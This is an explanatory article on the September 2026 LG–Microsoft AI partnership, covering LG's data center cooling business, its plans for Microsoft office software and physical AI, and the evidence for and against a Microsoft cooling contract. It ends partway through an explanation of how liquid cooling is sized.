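# The LG–Microsoft AI partnership of September 2026: data centers, office software and physical AI

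## Who are LG and Microsoft in this deal, and what does each need?

LG Group is a South Korean family of companies best known for home appliances, televisions and batteries. Microsoft is the American company behind Windows, the Office programs and Azure, one of the world's largest cloud computing services. On 21 September 2026, LG's chairman, Koo Kwang-mo, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and they agreed to expand their companies' work together on artificial intelligence. It was their first meeting, according to Moon (2026), in *LG, Microsoft step up AI partnership across data centers, physical AI*. LG hopes to sell equipment to Microsoft for its data centers. LG also plans to give its office staff Microsoft's AI software and to train AI models for factories, logistics and vehicles on Microsoft's cloud.

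An AI data center is a building full of servers with AI chips. It draws far more power per rack (cabinet of servers) than an ordinary data center, and almost all of that power becomes heat. LG Uplus, the group's telecoms company, is building one in Paju, north of Seoul. According to Lee (2026), it will be completed in 2027, with a capacity of 200 megawatts and room for up to 120,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. That is an average of about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, roughly what a portable electric heater draws.

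A hyperscaler is a company, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, that builds and runs data centers on a very large scale. Physical AI means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. In *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory to Advance Physical AI*, written for the chipmaker Nvidia, Madison Huang (2026) says LG's work in physical AI covers household robots, autonomous driving and factories. LG Electronics uses the term more loosely, for AI that "creates value in real-world environments", which is broad enough to include almost any industrial software.

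### LG is a group of separate companies

Koo has led LG Corp., the group's holding company, since June 2018, according to LG's *History*. The affiliates below it each have their own management, and the larger ones have their own stock exchange listings and outside shareholders. Koo can set a direction for the group and make introductions, but an affiliate has to sign any sales contract, deliver the goods and record the revenue. For instance, the US subsidiary of LG Electronics signed the large American cooling contract that LG announced in October 2026.

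LG Electronics makes appliances, televisions, vehicle electronics and air conditioning, and it would make the cooling equipment that Microsoft might buy. LG Energy Solution makes batteries for electric cars and for storing electricity at a site or on a grid. LG Chem spun it off in December 2020, and it listed in Seoul in January 2022. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 9.6 trillion won (LG Energy Solution, 2026). LG CNS, the group's IT services company, designs, builds and runs data centers for clients. LG Uplus sells mobile and broadband service and also operates its own data centers. LG AI Research, which the group founded in December 2020, develops the EXAONE family of AI models. LG Sciencepark is a research campus in western Seoul where several affiliates have laboratories. Moon reports that senior executives from LG Electronics, LG Uplus, LG CNS and LG Sciencepark went to Redmond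 with Koo.

"One LG" is LG's name for selling the products of several affiliates as one package. Three of them shared a stand at a trade fair in Singapore in October 2025: LG Electronics with its cooling equipment, LG CNS with design, construction and operation, and LG Energy Solution with the batteries that keep servers running during a power cut. LG Electronics' *LG Showcases Integrated Data Center Solutions at Data Center World Asia 2025* (2025) presents the package as a way for an operator to get everything from one partner. This appeals to a customer in a hurry, because LG makes the parts work together. A customer that already has a trusted supplier for each part has less reason to want the package.

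So far, the best-documented cases of One LG involve an LG company as the buyer. In Indonesia, a joint venture between LG CNS and the Sinar Mas Group won the contract to build an AI data center, and the project uses LG Electronics' chillers, the large refrigeration machines that cool a building's water. In Paju, LG Uplus owns the site, and Lee describes it as a base for combining the work of LG Electronics, LG Energy Solution and LG CNS. These projects give the affiliates practice in working together, but they don't offer much guidance on how an outside customer like Microsoft, with its own engineers and list of suppliers, would choose.

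### Microsoft as customer and supplier

To provide cloud services, Microsoft has to buy or lease buildings and fill them with servers, cooling machines, batteries and electrical gear. It then sells the computing capacity in those buildings, along with subscriptions to office software that increasingly runs on the same servers. LG is a plausible supplier and customer. It makes several of the things that go into a data center, employs many office workers, and runs factories that produce data for training AI models.

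Each company can be the other's customer. *LG chairman widens AI data center partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) describes Microsoft as a possible buyer of LG's cooling, power and infrastructure equipment, and LG as a buyer of Microsoft's cloud and of Microsoft 365 E7, its top office subscription. LG Electronics intends the software for its entire "knowledge workforce" (desk staff) worldwide.

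Microsoft is expanding its data centers in many countries, so it needs equipment makers that can supply reliable products quickly and in large volumes. It also needs equipment that older data centers didn't. Servers packed with GPUs give off more heat than air cooling alone can remove, and operators are turning to liquid cooling, according to the Korean-language daily 헤럴드경제 미주판's *LG전자, 북미서 5GW AIDC 냉각 설루션 장기 공급 계약 따냈다* (2026). This change in technology gives a newcomer a better chance than a settled market would, because buyers have to test new products anyway.

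Microsoft's half of the exchange is easier to carry out than LG's. LG can subscribe to office software as soon as it has agreed on a price, and Microsoft needs no new factory to provide it. LG earns nothing from its equipment until the equipment has passed tests and been ordered, shipped from a factory and installed.

### The steps from talks to revenue

Announcements about data center deals often use words such as "partnership" and "cooperation" for very different stages of a sale. The usual steps are these:

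| Step | What happens | Does the customer have to buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The supplier shows its products and the customer describes its needs | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or framework agreement | The two sides set out the business they mean to pursue together | No |
| Qualification | The customer, or a company whose design the customer follows, checks the product against a specification | No |
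| Purchase order | The customer orders stated goods at a stated price | Yes |
| Revenue | The supplier delivers and enters the sale in its accounts | It already has |

LG and Microsoft were in talks in December 2025, when LG affiliates showed their data center equipment at Redmond. LG has announced no purchase orders, sites, volumes or contract values under the September 2026 framework agreement, so Moon calls it a framework for future business. LG had signed a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia the month before that agreement (Nam, 2026, *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year*).

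Nvidia is also the clearest example of qualification. Besides selling chips, it publishes a design for the whole AI data center, called DSX, and approves equipment that meets the design's requirements as "DSX Ready". A coolant distribution unit (CDU), which pumps coolant to the servers and controls its temperature and pressure, must be able to remove at least 2.3 megawatts of heat to qualify. LG Electronics' 2.5-megawatt unit received the approval in September, Nam writes. A few days later LG Electronics announced that it had also become a "preferred" power and cooling partner in Nvidia's partner network, which should help it in hyperscalers' tenders, according to 김 (2026), in *LG전자, 엔비디아 '냉각 파트너' 됐다… MW급 AI 데이터센터 수주전 탄력*. Such approval makes a supplier eligible but does not oblige Nvidia or anyone else to place an order, and a hyperscaler can still apply a stricter specification of its own.

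The steps need not happen in a strict sequence. LG's smaller 600-kilowatt CDU met Nvidia's standards in July, before the memorandum existed. A supplier whose products have already passed can move quickly once a customer decides to buy, which is one reason to seek approvals before expecting any orders.

LG Electronics' contract with AIR Control Concepts, announced on 5 October 2026, illustrates the later steps. AIR Control Concepts is an American company that equips data centers and other large buildings. *LG Electronics secures North American AI data center cooling deal* (Ko, 2026) reported that LG will supply chillers for projects in the United States and Canada with a combined capacity of more than 5 gigawatts, or 25 times that of the Paju site. An LG official told 헤럴드경제 미주판 that the equipment had met the demanding technical and reliability specifications of very large data center projects.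 LG described the document as a definitive long-term supply agreement, under which it delivers in stages and does not have to bid again for each project.

LG disclosed neither the value nor the length of the contract, according to 윤 (2026), in *[특징주] LG전자, AI 데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 공급계약 7%대↑*. Investors had to rely on estimates that put the value in the trillions of won, and LG Electronics' shares rose by about 7% in early trading the next day. A missing price in an announcement is therefore weak evidence that no order exists. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, because LG has not announced an order at all. Because AIR operates between the manufacturer and the operator, a hyperscaler could also end up with LG chillers in its buildings without signing anything with LG.

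LG's data center cooling orders take seven to nine months to reach its sales figures, and most of the orders it has won in 2026 will start to appear in sales in 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *LG전자, B2B·구독 '질적 성장'…데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 수주 3조원 돌파*. An order that Microsoft placed in December 2026 would therefore begin to appear between July and September 2027. The delay is consistent with a large North American project that LG won in 2025 and began delivering and installing at full scale in 2026.

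### Why an appliance maker wants data center customers

LG Electronics earns little on what it sells to households. In the third quarter of 2026 it had sales of 23.82 trillion won (about $17 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar) and an operating profit of 781.9 billion won, according to LG Electronics' *3rd Quarter Results*. That is a margin of 3.3%. The results of its four divisions, as given by 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 연간 최대 이익 5兆 가시권…가전·전장 '쌍끌이'[종합]*, were as follows, with the margins worked out from the other two columns:

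| Division | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (billion won) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | 7.04 | 259.2 | 3.7% |
| Televisions and media | 5.02 | 146.7 | 2.9% |
| Vehicle electronics | 2.83 | 190.3 | 6.7% |
| Eco Solution (cooling and air conditioning) | 2.17 | 87.2 | 4.0% |

The company told investors in October that demand for appliances was recovering only slowly and that demand for televisions would fall in the fourth quarter from a year earlier. It also said that competition in appliances would intensify and that it could pass on only part of its rising costs to buyers of cheaper products.

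Cooling has looked like a better business. In 2025 the Eco Solution division earned an operating profit of 647.3 billion won on revenue of 9.32 trillion won, a margin of nearly 7% (LG Electronics, 2026). The whole company earned 2.48 trillion won on revenue of 89.2 trillion won (LG Electronics, 2026), so the division brought in about a tenth of the revenue and a quarter of the profit. This overstates the division's strength somewhat, because heavy marketing of display products and one-off reorganization costs reduced the company's total profit that year.

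Moving into data centers is also a smaller step for LG than it may seem. A chiller works like a household air conditioner, with a compressor driving refrigerant around a circuit, but it cools very large volumes of water. LG has made heating and cooling systems for about sixty years, and Ko notes that its customers include nuclear power plants and large hospitals, where a failure would be serious. LG has also recently supplied hyperscale data centers in North America, but has not named the operators.

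Sales to other businesses have not yet grown as this strategy implies. LG Electronics' business-to-business revenue, which includes vehicle electronics as well as cooling, rose 3.4% on the year to 6.10 trillion won in the third quarter. Total revenue grew by 8.9%, so the share from business customers fell from about 27% to just under 26%. The Eco Solution division's revenue was level with the 2.17 trillion won reported in LG Electronics' *LG Releases Third-quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025), while its operating profit fell by a third, from 132.9 billion won. 박 attributes the weaker profit to the cost of preparing for orders in new businesses.

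LG's total 2026 orders for AI data center cooling grew from about 600 billion won at the end of June to more than 3 trillion won (about $2.1 billion) by the time of its third-quarter results. That is close to a third of what the whole Eco Solution division sold in 2025. LG's chief financial officer, Kim Chang-tae, described the new contract as long-term, so deliveries may well stretch over several years rather than all counting as sales next year. The company's published target for chillers is about 1 trillion won of revenue in 2027, which it now expects to reach early.

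LG is already spending in expectation of more orders. It is investing 220 billion won in a new plant in Virginia, due in 2027, and in additional production lines at Pyeongtaek and Changwon in South Korea. Repeated direct orders from a hyperscaler would help keep those lines busy.

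## What did LG and Microsoft agree in September 2026?

Koo and Nadella met on Monday, 21 September 2026, and LG announced a "strategic partnership" with Microsoft the same day. It was already Tuesday morning in Seoul when LG made the announcement, and some Korean reports give the later date. *구광모, MS와 'AI 혈맹' 맺고 멕시코行…추석 연휴도 반납* (박, 2026) dates the meeting itself to 22 September. The meeting cannot have taken place on that date in Redmond, because the technology site ZDNet Korea had published its report by 9:28 a.m. on 22 September in Seoul, when it was still Monday afternoon in Washington state.

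*LG-MS, "AI 생태계 가속" 전략 파트너십 체결* (이, 2026), the ZDNet Korea report, gives the fullest list of participants. Kwon Bong-seok, LG's chief operating officer, accompanied Koo, as did the chief executives of LG Electronics (Lyu Jae-cheol), LG Uplus (Hong Bum-shik) and LG CNS (Hyun Shin-gyoon), and the head of LG Sciencepark, Jung Soo-heon. The report names only Nadella from Microsoft. It names no one from LG Energy Solution, whose batteries would be an obvious part of any offer of power equipment, but the list ends with the Korean equivalent of "and others", so the omission may mean nothing.

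LG called this Koo's first meeting with Nadella, but other LG executives already knew Microsoft's leadership. The heads of four affiliates, including LG Energy Solution, had met Nadella around a technology showcase in December 2025, according to *LG executives discuss AI tech with Microsoft's Nadella*. Hyun had gone to Redmond in 2023 for a "top management meeting" between LG CNS and Microsoft (Microsoft, 2023). LG used the same name for the September 2026 meeting, but this time the chairman of the whole group led the delegation. LG said it would pool the group's capabilities under "One LG" to get the most out of the partnership. It said the agreement followed several months of working-level talks and executive contacts since the showcase.

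### Data center equipment

LG and Microsoft agreed to look together for opportunities for LG to supply Microsoft with cooling, power and IT equipment as Microsoft expands its data centers worldwide. In the short term, they plan to identify more specifically where LG could supply high-capacity cooling, focusing on AI data centers at "major strategic locations". In the medium to long term, they want to extend the work to prefabricated data centers, which builders assemble on site from factory-made modules. LG did not say how many years either period covers.

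Reports differ on how far the cooling business has advanced, so it is safest to treat cooling as the first item on the agenda, not as an agreed sale. Moon writes that near-term *discussions* will center on high-capacity cooling equipment. Nam writes that the two sides will concentrate on *supplying* LG Electronics' cooling for Microsoft's projects, which could suggest that Microsoft has already chosen the product. But Nam also introduces the whole subject as business opportunities that the two sides will "explore", and according to the Korean text in ZDNet Korea, the companies plan to firm up the "supply opportunity".

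LG added that it would establish itself as a real supply partner in Microsoft's expansion. This is LG's ambition, and achieving it depends on Microsoft's purchasing decisions.

### Office software

LG plans to introduce Microsoft's AI and cloud platforms for its office staff, including the Copilot assistant and Microsoft 365 E7, and the companies intend to speed up this work "in the near future". LG describes the plan as part of becoming an "AI-native" company. According to 이 of ZDNet Korea, LG wants to design a working environment that meets its security, cost and operational needs, as well as giving staff AI tools. Designing that environment takes time, so LG could sign up for the software well before most of its staff use it.

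Neither the ZDNet Korea report nor Nam's gives a number of users or a starting date. The ZDNet Korea report attributes the plan to "LG" and applies it to office workers company-wide, which could mean the whole group. Nam attributes it to LG Electronics, whose staff alone would need far fewer subscriptions.

### Physical AI

LG is also the customer in the physical AI part. It will use Microsoft's cloud to develop and train AI models for manufacturing, logistics and mobility more quickly. The companies also intend to combine their infrastructure and platforms to build a "data flywheel", a loop in which machines at work produce data, the data improves the model, and the better model goes back into the machines.

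The Korean report says LG will use the cloud, while Nam writes that LG "plans to use" it. The difference is small because neither gives a computing capacity, budget or date. The announcement also doesn't specify who would control the factory data in the flywheel and the models trained on it. This matters more to LG than the choice of cloud, because the data comes from its factories.

| Part | Supplier | Customer | Timing | Wording |
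|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, power and IT equipment | LG | Microsoft | Cooling in the short term, prefabricated data centers in the medium to long term | The two sides will "explore" opportunities |
| Microsoft 365 E7 and other AI and cloud platforms | Microsoft | LG | "Near future" | LG "plans" to introduce them |
| Cloud computing for physical AI | Microsoft | LG | None given | LG "will use" or "plans to use" it |

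The wording is firmer where LG is the customer, as one would expect from an announcement by LG, which can state what it plans to buy but cannot announce a purchase on Microsoft's behalf. This is a little awkward for LG's shareholders, because the spending is more definite than the possible income. Even so, a plan to introduce software leaves LG free to start late, begin with a few departments or negotiate a lower price.

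### What the companies left out

The reports include no orders, sites, volumes or prices, and they don't specify the partnership's duration or whether it is exclusive. It is also unclear which LG company, if any, would be the legal party to an agreement, which matters because each affiliate signs its own contracts.

The partnership has no set duration, so outsiders have no date on which they could fairly say that the equipment talks had failed, and the companies could let the talks lapse without announcing anything. A supply contract with delivery dates would be easier to check.

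LG has probably not promised Microsoft exclusive use of its cooling equipment, because it is still selling to others. Two weeks after the Redmond meeting, LG Electronics announced its contract with AIR Control Concepts, which according to Ko covers projects for leading global data center operators. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Microsoft has promised to prefer LG, either.

The AIR announcement gave no price, but it named the partner, the product (an air-cooled centrifugal chiller), the region and the total capacity of the projects. LG evidently publishes such details when it has them and is allowed to. They were missing in September most likely because LG and Microsoft had not yet settled them. It is less likely that Microsoft asked for confidentiality, though LG has also not named its existing hyperscale customers.

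### "Signed" or "discussed"?

Korean and English-language outlets described the event in different terms. ZDNet Korea wrote in its headline that LG and Microsoft had "signed" a strategic partnership, and in the line below that they were "discussing" cooperation. According to the article, LG said it had signed a partnership, and the two sides discussed opportunities at the meeting. The *Electronic Times*, a Korean technology daily, also reported a signed partnership and used the phrase "AI alliance" in its headline (이, 2026, *LG, MS와 'AI 동맹' 강화 …구광모-나델라 美 회동*). 박, writing for the news site inews24, used the strongest term, "blood alliance", a Korean expression for allies who have fought a war together.

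Nam, who worked from a LinkedIn post by LG Electronics, was the most cautious and wrote that Koo and Nadella "discussed strategic collaboration". Moon took a middle position, writing that the two men agreed on a broader partnership.

Much of the difference comes from the Korean word *chegyeol* (체결), which means concluding or signing and which Koreans commonly use for treaties and contracts. The companies may well have signed a document, as readers who see the word in a headline will naturally assume, but the reports do not identify one. A "strategic partnership" is not a particular type of document. By contrast, Nam identified LG's August agreement with Nvidia as a memorandum, and the photograph showed Koo and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, just after the signing. The photograph from Redmond shows Koo and Nadella posing together, and its captions vary between outlets in the same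 way as the articles.

The two descriptions can both be true. The companies may have signed a general statement that they will work together in three areas, then discussed the equipment, software and cloud services involved. The signed statement would still be of some use to LG, because it would give LG's sales teams a reason to ask for meetings and Microsoft's engineers a reason to test LG's products, but it would not oblige Microsoft to buy anything.

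The name of an agreement does not reliably show how much business it involves. In July 2026 the South Korean government announced that Samsung Electronics and SK would supply memory chips and related services to Broadcom, Nvidia and other technology companies over five years. The total was $950 billion, according to 송 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*. Samsung's share, worth $200 billion, rested on a business agreement with Broadcom of the kind that Koreans often translate as a memorandum of understanding. Yet Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, told reporters that "cooperation" here meant a kind of long-term purchase contract, and that the Korean companies had in effect secured firm advance orders. Kim was describing deals his government was promoting, so his account deserves some caution, but the announcement did give a total value and a period of years.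 LG and Microsoft have announced neither, and LG has not described the partnership as a purchase contract.

### Where the public account comes from

Microsoft has made no known public statement about the September meeting. The public account comes from LG's press statement and LG Electronics' LinkedIn post, which also supplied the photograph that several outlets printed. The news reports agree on the three parts, but they largely repeat LG's information, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent reporting would be. LG's account is good evidence of what LG intends to do, but only indirect evidence of what Microsoft intends, particularly whether Microsoft regards LG as a likely supplier or as one of many companies whose equipment it is willing to look at.

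Microsoft and Nvidia have both published their own accounts of work with LG. Microsoft's newsroom carried the report of the 2023 meeting with LG CNS and named the senior Microsoft executive who attended, Judson Althoff. Nvidia published Huang's article on its work with LG in June 2026. A similar article from Microsoft would have shown which parts of the September announcement it was willing to endorse publicly.

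Microsoft's apparent silence is only weak evidence against the deal, however. Microsoft has many suppliers and large software customers, and a possible purchase of cooling equipment matters much less to its business than to LG's. A buyer that is still comparing suppliers also has good reason to say little, because publicly praising one would weaken its position in price negotiations. LG hopes to win Microsoft's orders, so it is unlikely to have published an account, with Nadella's photograph attached, that Microsoft would dispute.

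Five weeks after the meeting, the published description was still general. 서울신문's *글로벌 빅테크들과 ‘AI 동맹’ 속도 내는 LG* (2026), from 26 October, summarizes the Microsoft partnership as cooperation in the same three areas. It describes the Nvidia partnership in more commercial terms, reporting that LG was working to turn it into business in robots, AI factories and mobility.

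## What came of the earlier agreements between LG and Microsoft?

LG and Microsoft announced partnerships in 2019, 2020 and 2025. The first two concerned software that LG would build on Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies extended their partnership to cooling for Microsoft's data centers, and over the next few months LG and the press described LG's sales to Microsoft in increasingly definite terms. But in December 2025, LG Electronics said in a regulatory filing that there was no signed deal.

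### Vehicles and buildings, 2019 and 2020

On 8 January 2019 LG Electronics and Microsoft announced a memorandum of understanding on self-driving software and infotainment (a car's screens, navigation and entertainment). LG planned to train its driving software on Azure, and to use Microsoft's AI in driver-assistance systems and in cameras that monitor the driver and the road ahead. Recordings from the road would go into a library on Azure, and LG would use them to improve the software, which is essentially the "data flywheel" of the 2026 agreement applied to cars. LG said in its press release (2019) that software that needed more than a day to learn a city's traffic patterns would need only minutes on Azure.

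Exactly a year later, the companies signed a second memorandum in Las Vegas, Lee reports in *LG Electronics and Microsoft Strengthen B2B Partnership... "Accelerating Digital Transformation"*. LG would combine webOS Auto, its infotainment software, with Microsoft's platform for connected vehicles, and offer passengers internet radio, video streaming and a voice assistant. The second memorandum also added BECON, LG's system for controlling heating and air conditioning in large buildings, and LG intended to develop the next version with Azure.

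The second memorandum was a result of the first, since LG (2020) presented it as an extension of the vehicle work to commercial buildings. But LG's 2020 announcement was again mostly about plans and named no carmaker, vehicle model or building that was using the joint software. Some of the work may have reached products without publicity, because carmakers rarely advertise which cloud their dashboard supplier used. LG was mainly the user of Microsoft's technology in both memoranda, so they are poor evidence of how Microsoft behaves as a buyer of LG's equipment.

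### AI agents and chillers, 2025

William Cho (Cho Joo-wan), then chief executive of LG Electronics, first met Nadella in May 2024 at Microsoft's CEO Summit, an annual invitation-only event for heads of large companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Joo Wan and Satya Nadella to Meet Again in Two Months* (2025). On 6 January 2025, the eve of the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, Cho announced a "strategic partnership" with Microsoft. It mainly covered AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) in homes, vehicles, hotels and offices. LG also said its 2025 televisions would give access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to KED Global's *LG Electronics, Microsoft sign strategic partnership on AI agents* (2025).

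Judson Althoff announced the data center part at Cho's event. He was Microsoft's chief commercial officer, so this was a clearer public endorsement of LG's cooling business than anything known from Microsoft about the 2026 agreement. Still, the press release from LG (2025) described only a plan to create more efficient data centers together using LG's chillers and other cooling technology, with no quantities or sites.

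Cho was more definite at a press conference two days later, saying that Microsoft was going to build many data centers and that LG's chillers would go into them. The Asia Business Daily's *Supporting Chillers in Data Centers... Jo Joo-wan, LG Electronics President* quotes Cho calling this "a very significant business opportunity".

Cho and Nadella met again in Seoul on 26 March 2025. They discussed AI agents, data centers and LG's plans in India, where LG Electronics was preparing a stock market listing and wanted to run AI projects using Microsoft's local infrastructure and staff. LG Electronics announced that it had agreed to provide cooling for Microsoft's data centers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ju-wan LG Electronics CEO "Discussing AI Joint Development Collaboration with MS"*. They also discussed adding backup power from LG Energy Solution and experience in running data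 centers from LG CNS. LG was therefore offering Microsoft something like the "One LG" package 18 months before Koo went to Redmond.

In April, Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to use LG Electronics cooling infrastructure in some AI data centers* reported that Microsoft planned to use LG's equipment in an unspecified number of upcoming data centers. The article attributes the plan to LG, which was launching a range of data center cooling products at a trade fair that week, although the headline suggests a purchase. The companies had not announced the size or scope of any deal. By May, The Asia Business Daily was treating the chiller sale as settled and expected Cho and Nadella to discuss extending it when they met at that year's summit.

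The software work showed results within months. In January 2025, LG's small home robot, the Q9, used Microsoft's speech recognition and speech synthesis. The version Cho showed Nadella in March also used Bing search and Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for accessing OpenAI's models. LG planned to launch the robot that year. There was no comparable progress report on cooling.

### The December 2025 showcase

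On 1 December 2025, LG held an "AIDC Tech Show" (AIDC stands for AI data center) on Microsoft's Redmond campus. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Hits Record High on Hopes for AI Data Center Partnership* (2025) lists eight participants, six of them from LG: LG Electronics, LG Energy Solution, LG CNS, LG Uplus, the component maker LG Innotek and LG Sciencepark. The other two, LS Cable and LS Electric, make cables and electrical equipment and belong to LS Group, which split from LG in the early 2000s.

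*LG executives discuss AI tech with Microsoft's Nadella* mentions energy storage, cooling hardware, systems for recovering waste heat, and a direct-current grid among LG's exhibits. The grid distributes power around a data center as direct current to reduce losses. The reports do not specify what the two LS companies showed, but it was probably related to the grid, because in April 2026 LG presented a direct-current grid it had developed with both of them and LG Energy Solution.

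Reports agree that Nadella met LG's executives but differ on the setting. 매일경제's *LG Electronics soars on data center talks with Microsoft* lists Nadella among those at the show, along with Lyu Jae-cheol, who had succeeded Cho as chief executive of LG Electronics. The newspaper's other report places the talks in Seattle, after the LG companies had set up their booth. Both reports rely on unnamed industry sources, so it is unclear whether Nadella toured the exhibits or only met the delegation.

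Sources of the same kind told 매일경제 that Microsoft had responded positively to LG's products and its proposal for a long-term partnership, and that talks were continuing. Anyone who could describe Microsoft's reaction at the meeting probably worked for one of the companies involved, and the LG side had the most to gain from a favorable account. Even these sources did not claim that LG had won an order.

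Citing unnamed industry sources, the *Korea Economic Daily* reported that LG Electronics, LG Energy Solution and other affiliates were "set to supply" Microsoft's AI data centers with important parts and software, including temperature controls and energy storage. LG Electronics responded with a regulatory filing on 5 December. It said that Microsoft and LG affiliates were pursuing general cooperation on data centers but had signed no specific deal (Lee, 2025, *LG Elec says Microsoft and LG affiliates pursuing cooperation on data centres*, Reuters).

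The filing deserves more weight than the earlier remarks, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors in a formal disclosure and LG had little reason to play down good news. In light of the filing, LG's statement in March that it had agreed to provide cooling most likely meant that the two companies had an understanding in principle, without the quantities and prices that would make it a contract.

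### The "multi-billion" contract

Some websites nevertheless reported a very large sale. Introl, which sells data center deployment services, published *LG-Microsoft Multi-Billion $ Cooling Deal* (2026) on 1 January. The article states that LG Electronics signed a "multi-billion dollar annual agreement" in December 2025. The deal supposedly covered chillers, CDUs and cold plates, the metal plates that carry heat away from chips, for Microsoft's data centers worldwide.

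Introl's source for the signing is *LG Electronics' Data Center Cooling Strategy 2025*, by the market intelligence firm EnkiAI. A companion EnkiAI article, *LG Electronics' Data Center Energy Strategy 2025*, repeats the claim and credits KED Global, the English-language site of the *Korea Economic Daily*. That newspaper also published the report LG had answered in its filing. Reuters' summary of that report mentions neither a signed contract nor a sum of money.

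Introl also cites the Data Center Dynamics article from April 2025, but dates it to December. The wrong date makes an old report about an unspecified number of sites look like new confirmation of a huge contract.

LG could have signed a contract later in December, after the filing, but its own figures make one of this size very unlikely. "Multi-billion" means at least $2 billion a year. LG's 2027 target for chiller revenue from all its customers was only about $700 million, and its AI data center cooling orders in the first half of 2026 were about $430 million. Sales of CDUs and cold plates would hardly close the gap. If LG already had such a contract, it would also have had no need to agree with Microsoft, nine months later, to look for opportunities to supply Microsoft.

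### Has LG delivered cooling equipment to Microsoft?

No known English-language source confirms that LG has delivered cooling equipment to a Microsoft site. The Korean trade press may have more detail. LG has large American customers it has not named, and Microsoft could be among them.

By April 2025 LG had signed a deal worth tens of millions of dollars to supply more than 100 chillers for one data center project, according to Data Center Dynamics. On 4 September 2025 Cho announced on LinkedIn that LG had won a contract to cool a large data center in the United States. The Asia Business Daily called it the first American AI data center contract that LG had disclosed and valued it at tens of billions of won. Financial News' *Jo Juwan, CEO of LG Electronics, "Supplying Cooling Solutions* (2025) put it in the hundreds of billions. In November LG (2025) mentioned a contract for a hyperscale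 data center under construction in North America, which was probably the same project.

Microsoft is unlikely to be a direct customer for that project, because LG announced the contract in September and said in December that it had no specific deal with Microsoft. The filing does not rule out an indirect sale through a contractor, or through a developer that leases the finished building to Microsoft.

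LG's later statements are too general to show whether it supplied Microsoft. In October 2026 James Lee, who heads LG Electronics' cooling business, spoke of its "rapidly expanding experience in supplying leading big tech companies", as quoted by Ko. This is good evidence that some large technology companies use LG's equipment, but several companies besides Microsoft fit the description.

### Slow approvals and secret customers

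In 2025, confident statements about chillers for Microsoft came months before a filing that reported no deal. That is a reason to discount similar statements about the 2026 agreement until LG or Microsoft identifies an order. LG's supporters could reply that large customers take years to approve a new supplier and often forbid suppliers to name them.

The first part of this reply is convincing for liquid cooling. A leak or a failed pump can shut down very expensive servers, so buyers test the equipment thoroughly. LG obtained its first Nvidia approval for a CDU only in July 2026, 18 months after the CES announcement, and the unit had to meet more than 100 technical criteria. LG Electronics said the approval would speed up qualification by hyperscalers, which implies that some of that work remained. Given that timeline, the lack of a Microsoft order for CDUs in 2025 is unsurprising.

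That explanation is less convincing for chillers, which Cho said would go into Microsoft's data centers. LG was already winning data center orders for them in 2025, so other buyers had evidently finished their checks. Microsoft may have stricter requirements, or it may have preferred the suppliers it already had.

Secrecy could explain why LG leaves out its customers' names, and Microsoft could have placed an order in 2026 without outsiders knowing. However, no public evidence shows that Microsoft has required LG to keep orders secret. Secrecy also does not easily explain the December 2025 filing, in which LG stated that no specific deal existed, because a company bound to silence can decline to comment.

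Contacts between the companies became broader and more senior. Cho represented LG Electronics alone in January 2025, eight LG companies went to Redmond that December, and the chairman of the whole group followed in September 2026. Microsoft's continued willingness to meet is a modestly good sign for LG's equipment business. But Microsoft also had cloud services and software to sell to LG, so Nadella had a reason to attend whether or not Microsoft wanted LG's chillers.

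## How would LG's equipment cool an AI data center?

LG has not said which products it means by the "high-capacity cooling" it hopes to supply to Microsoft. Two of its machines fit the description. The coolant distribution unit (CDU) stands near the server racks, and the chiller usually stands outdoors, on the ground or a roof. Many data centers need both, but an operator can buy one from LG and the other from a competitor.

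### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled server, a cold plate sits on the chip and absorbs its heat. Coolant flows through narrow channels inside the plate, which maximize its contact with the metal, and leaves several degrees warmer.

The coolant is mostly water. The mixture listed in *Liquid Cooling Components*, a datasheet from the American server maker Supermicro, is one quarter propylene glycol by weight. The glycol helps stop bacteria from growing in the pipes.

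The warm coolant then returns to the CDU, where it flows along one side of a stack of thin metal plates while the building's water flows along the other. Heat passes through the metal without the liquids mixing, and the pumps send the cooled liquid back to the servers. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels from dirt in the building's pipes. A leak inside a server can also release only the liquid in the smaller loop.

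The building's water carries the heat to the chiller, where the water flows past a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature. As the refrigerant boils, it takes heat from the water. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and fans blow that air across coils containing the vapor. The vapor loses heat to the air and turns back into liquid. The liquid then passes through a valve, which lowers its pressure and makes it cold enough to take heat from the water again.

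LG makes the cold plates, CDUs and chillers, and calls the range "Chip-to-Chiller". It also makes the chillers' compressors. Its control software monitors the equipment remotely and checks for early signs of wear, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Accelerates Expansion of AI Data Center HVAC Business*.

Under an agreement with LG, the Korean contractor GS Neotek handles installation, according to Voltgrid News' *LG Electronics, GS Neotek Sign MOU on AI Data Center Liquid Cooling* (2026). LG is also trying to reduce the work needed on site. In September 2026 it showed a shipping container fitted with pumps, valves and an emergency buffer tank, according to 황's *LG전자, '모듈형 냉각' 앞세워 AI 데이터센터 시장 공략* (2026). Because these parts are already installed, builders can connect the container to the chillers with less welding and assembly. They can add more containers as the data center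 grows.

### How much liquid does it take?

One formula determines the size of the pumps and pipes:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

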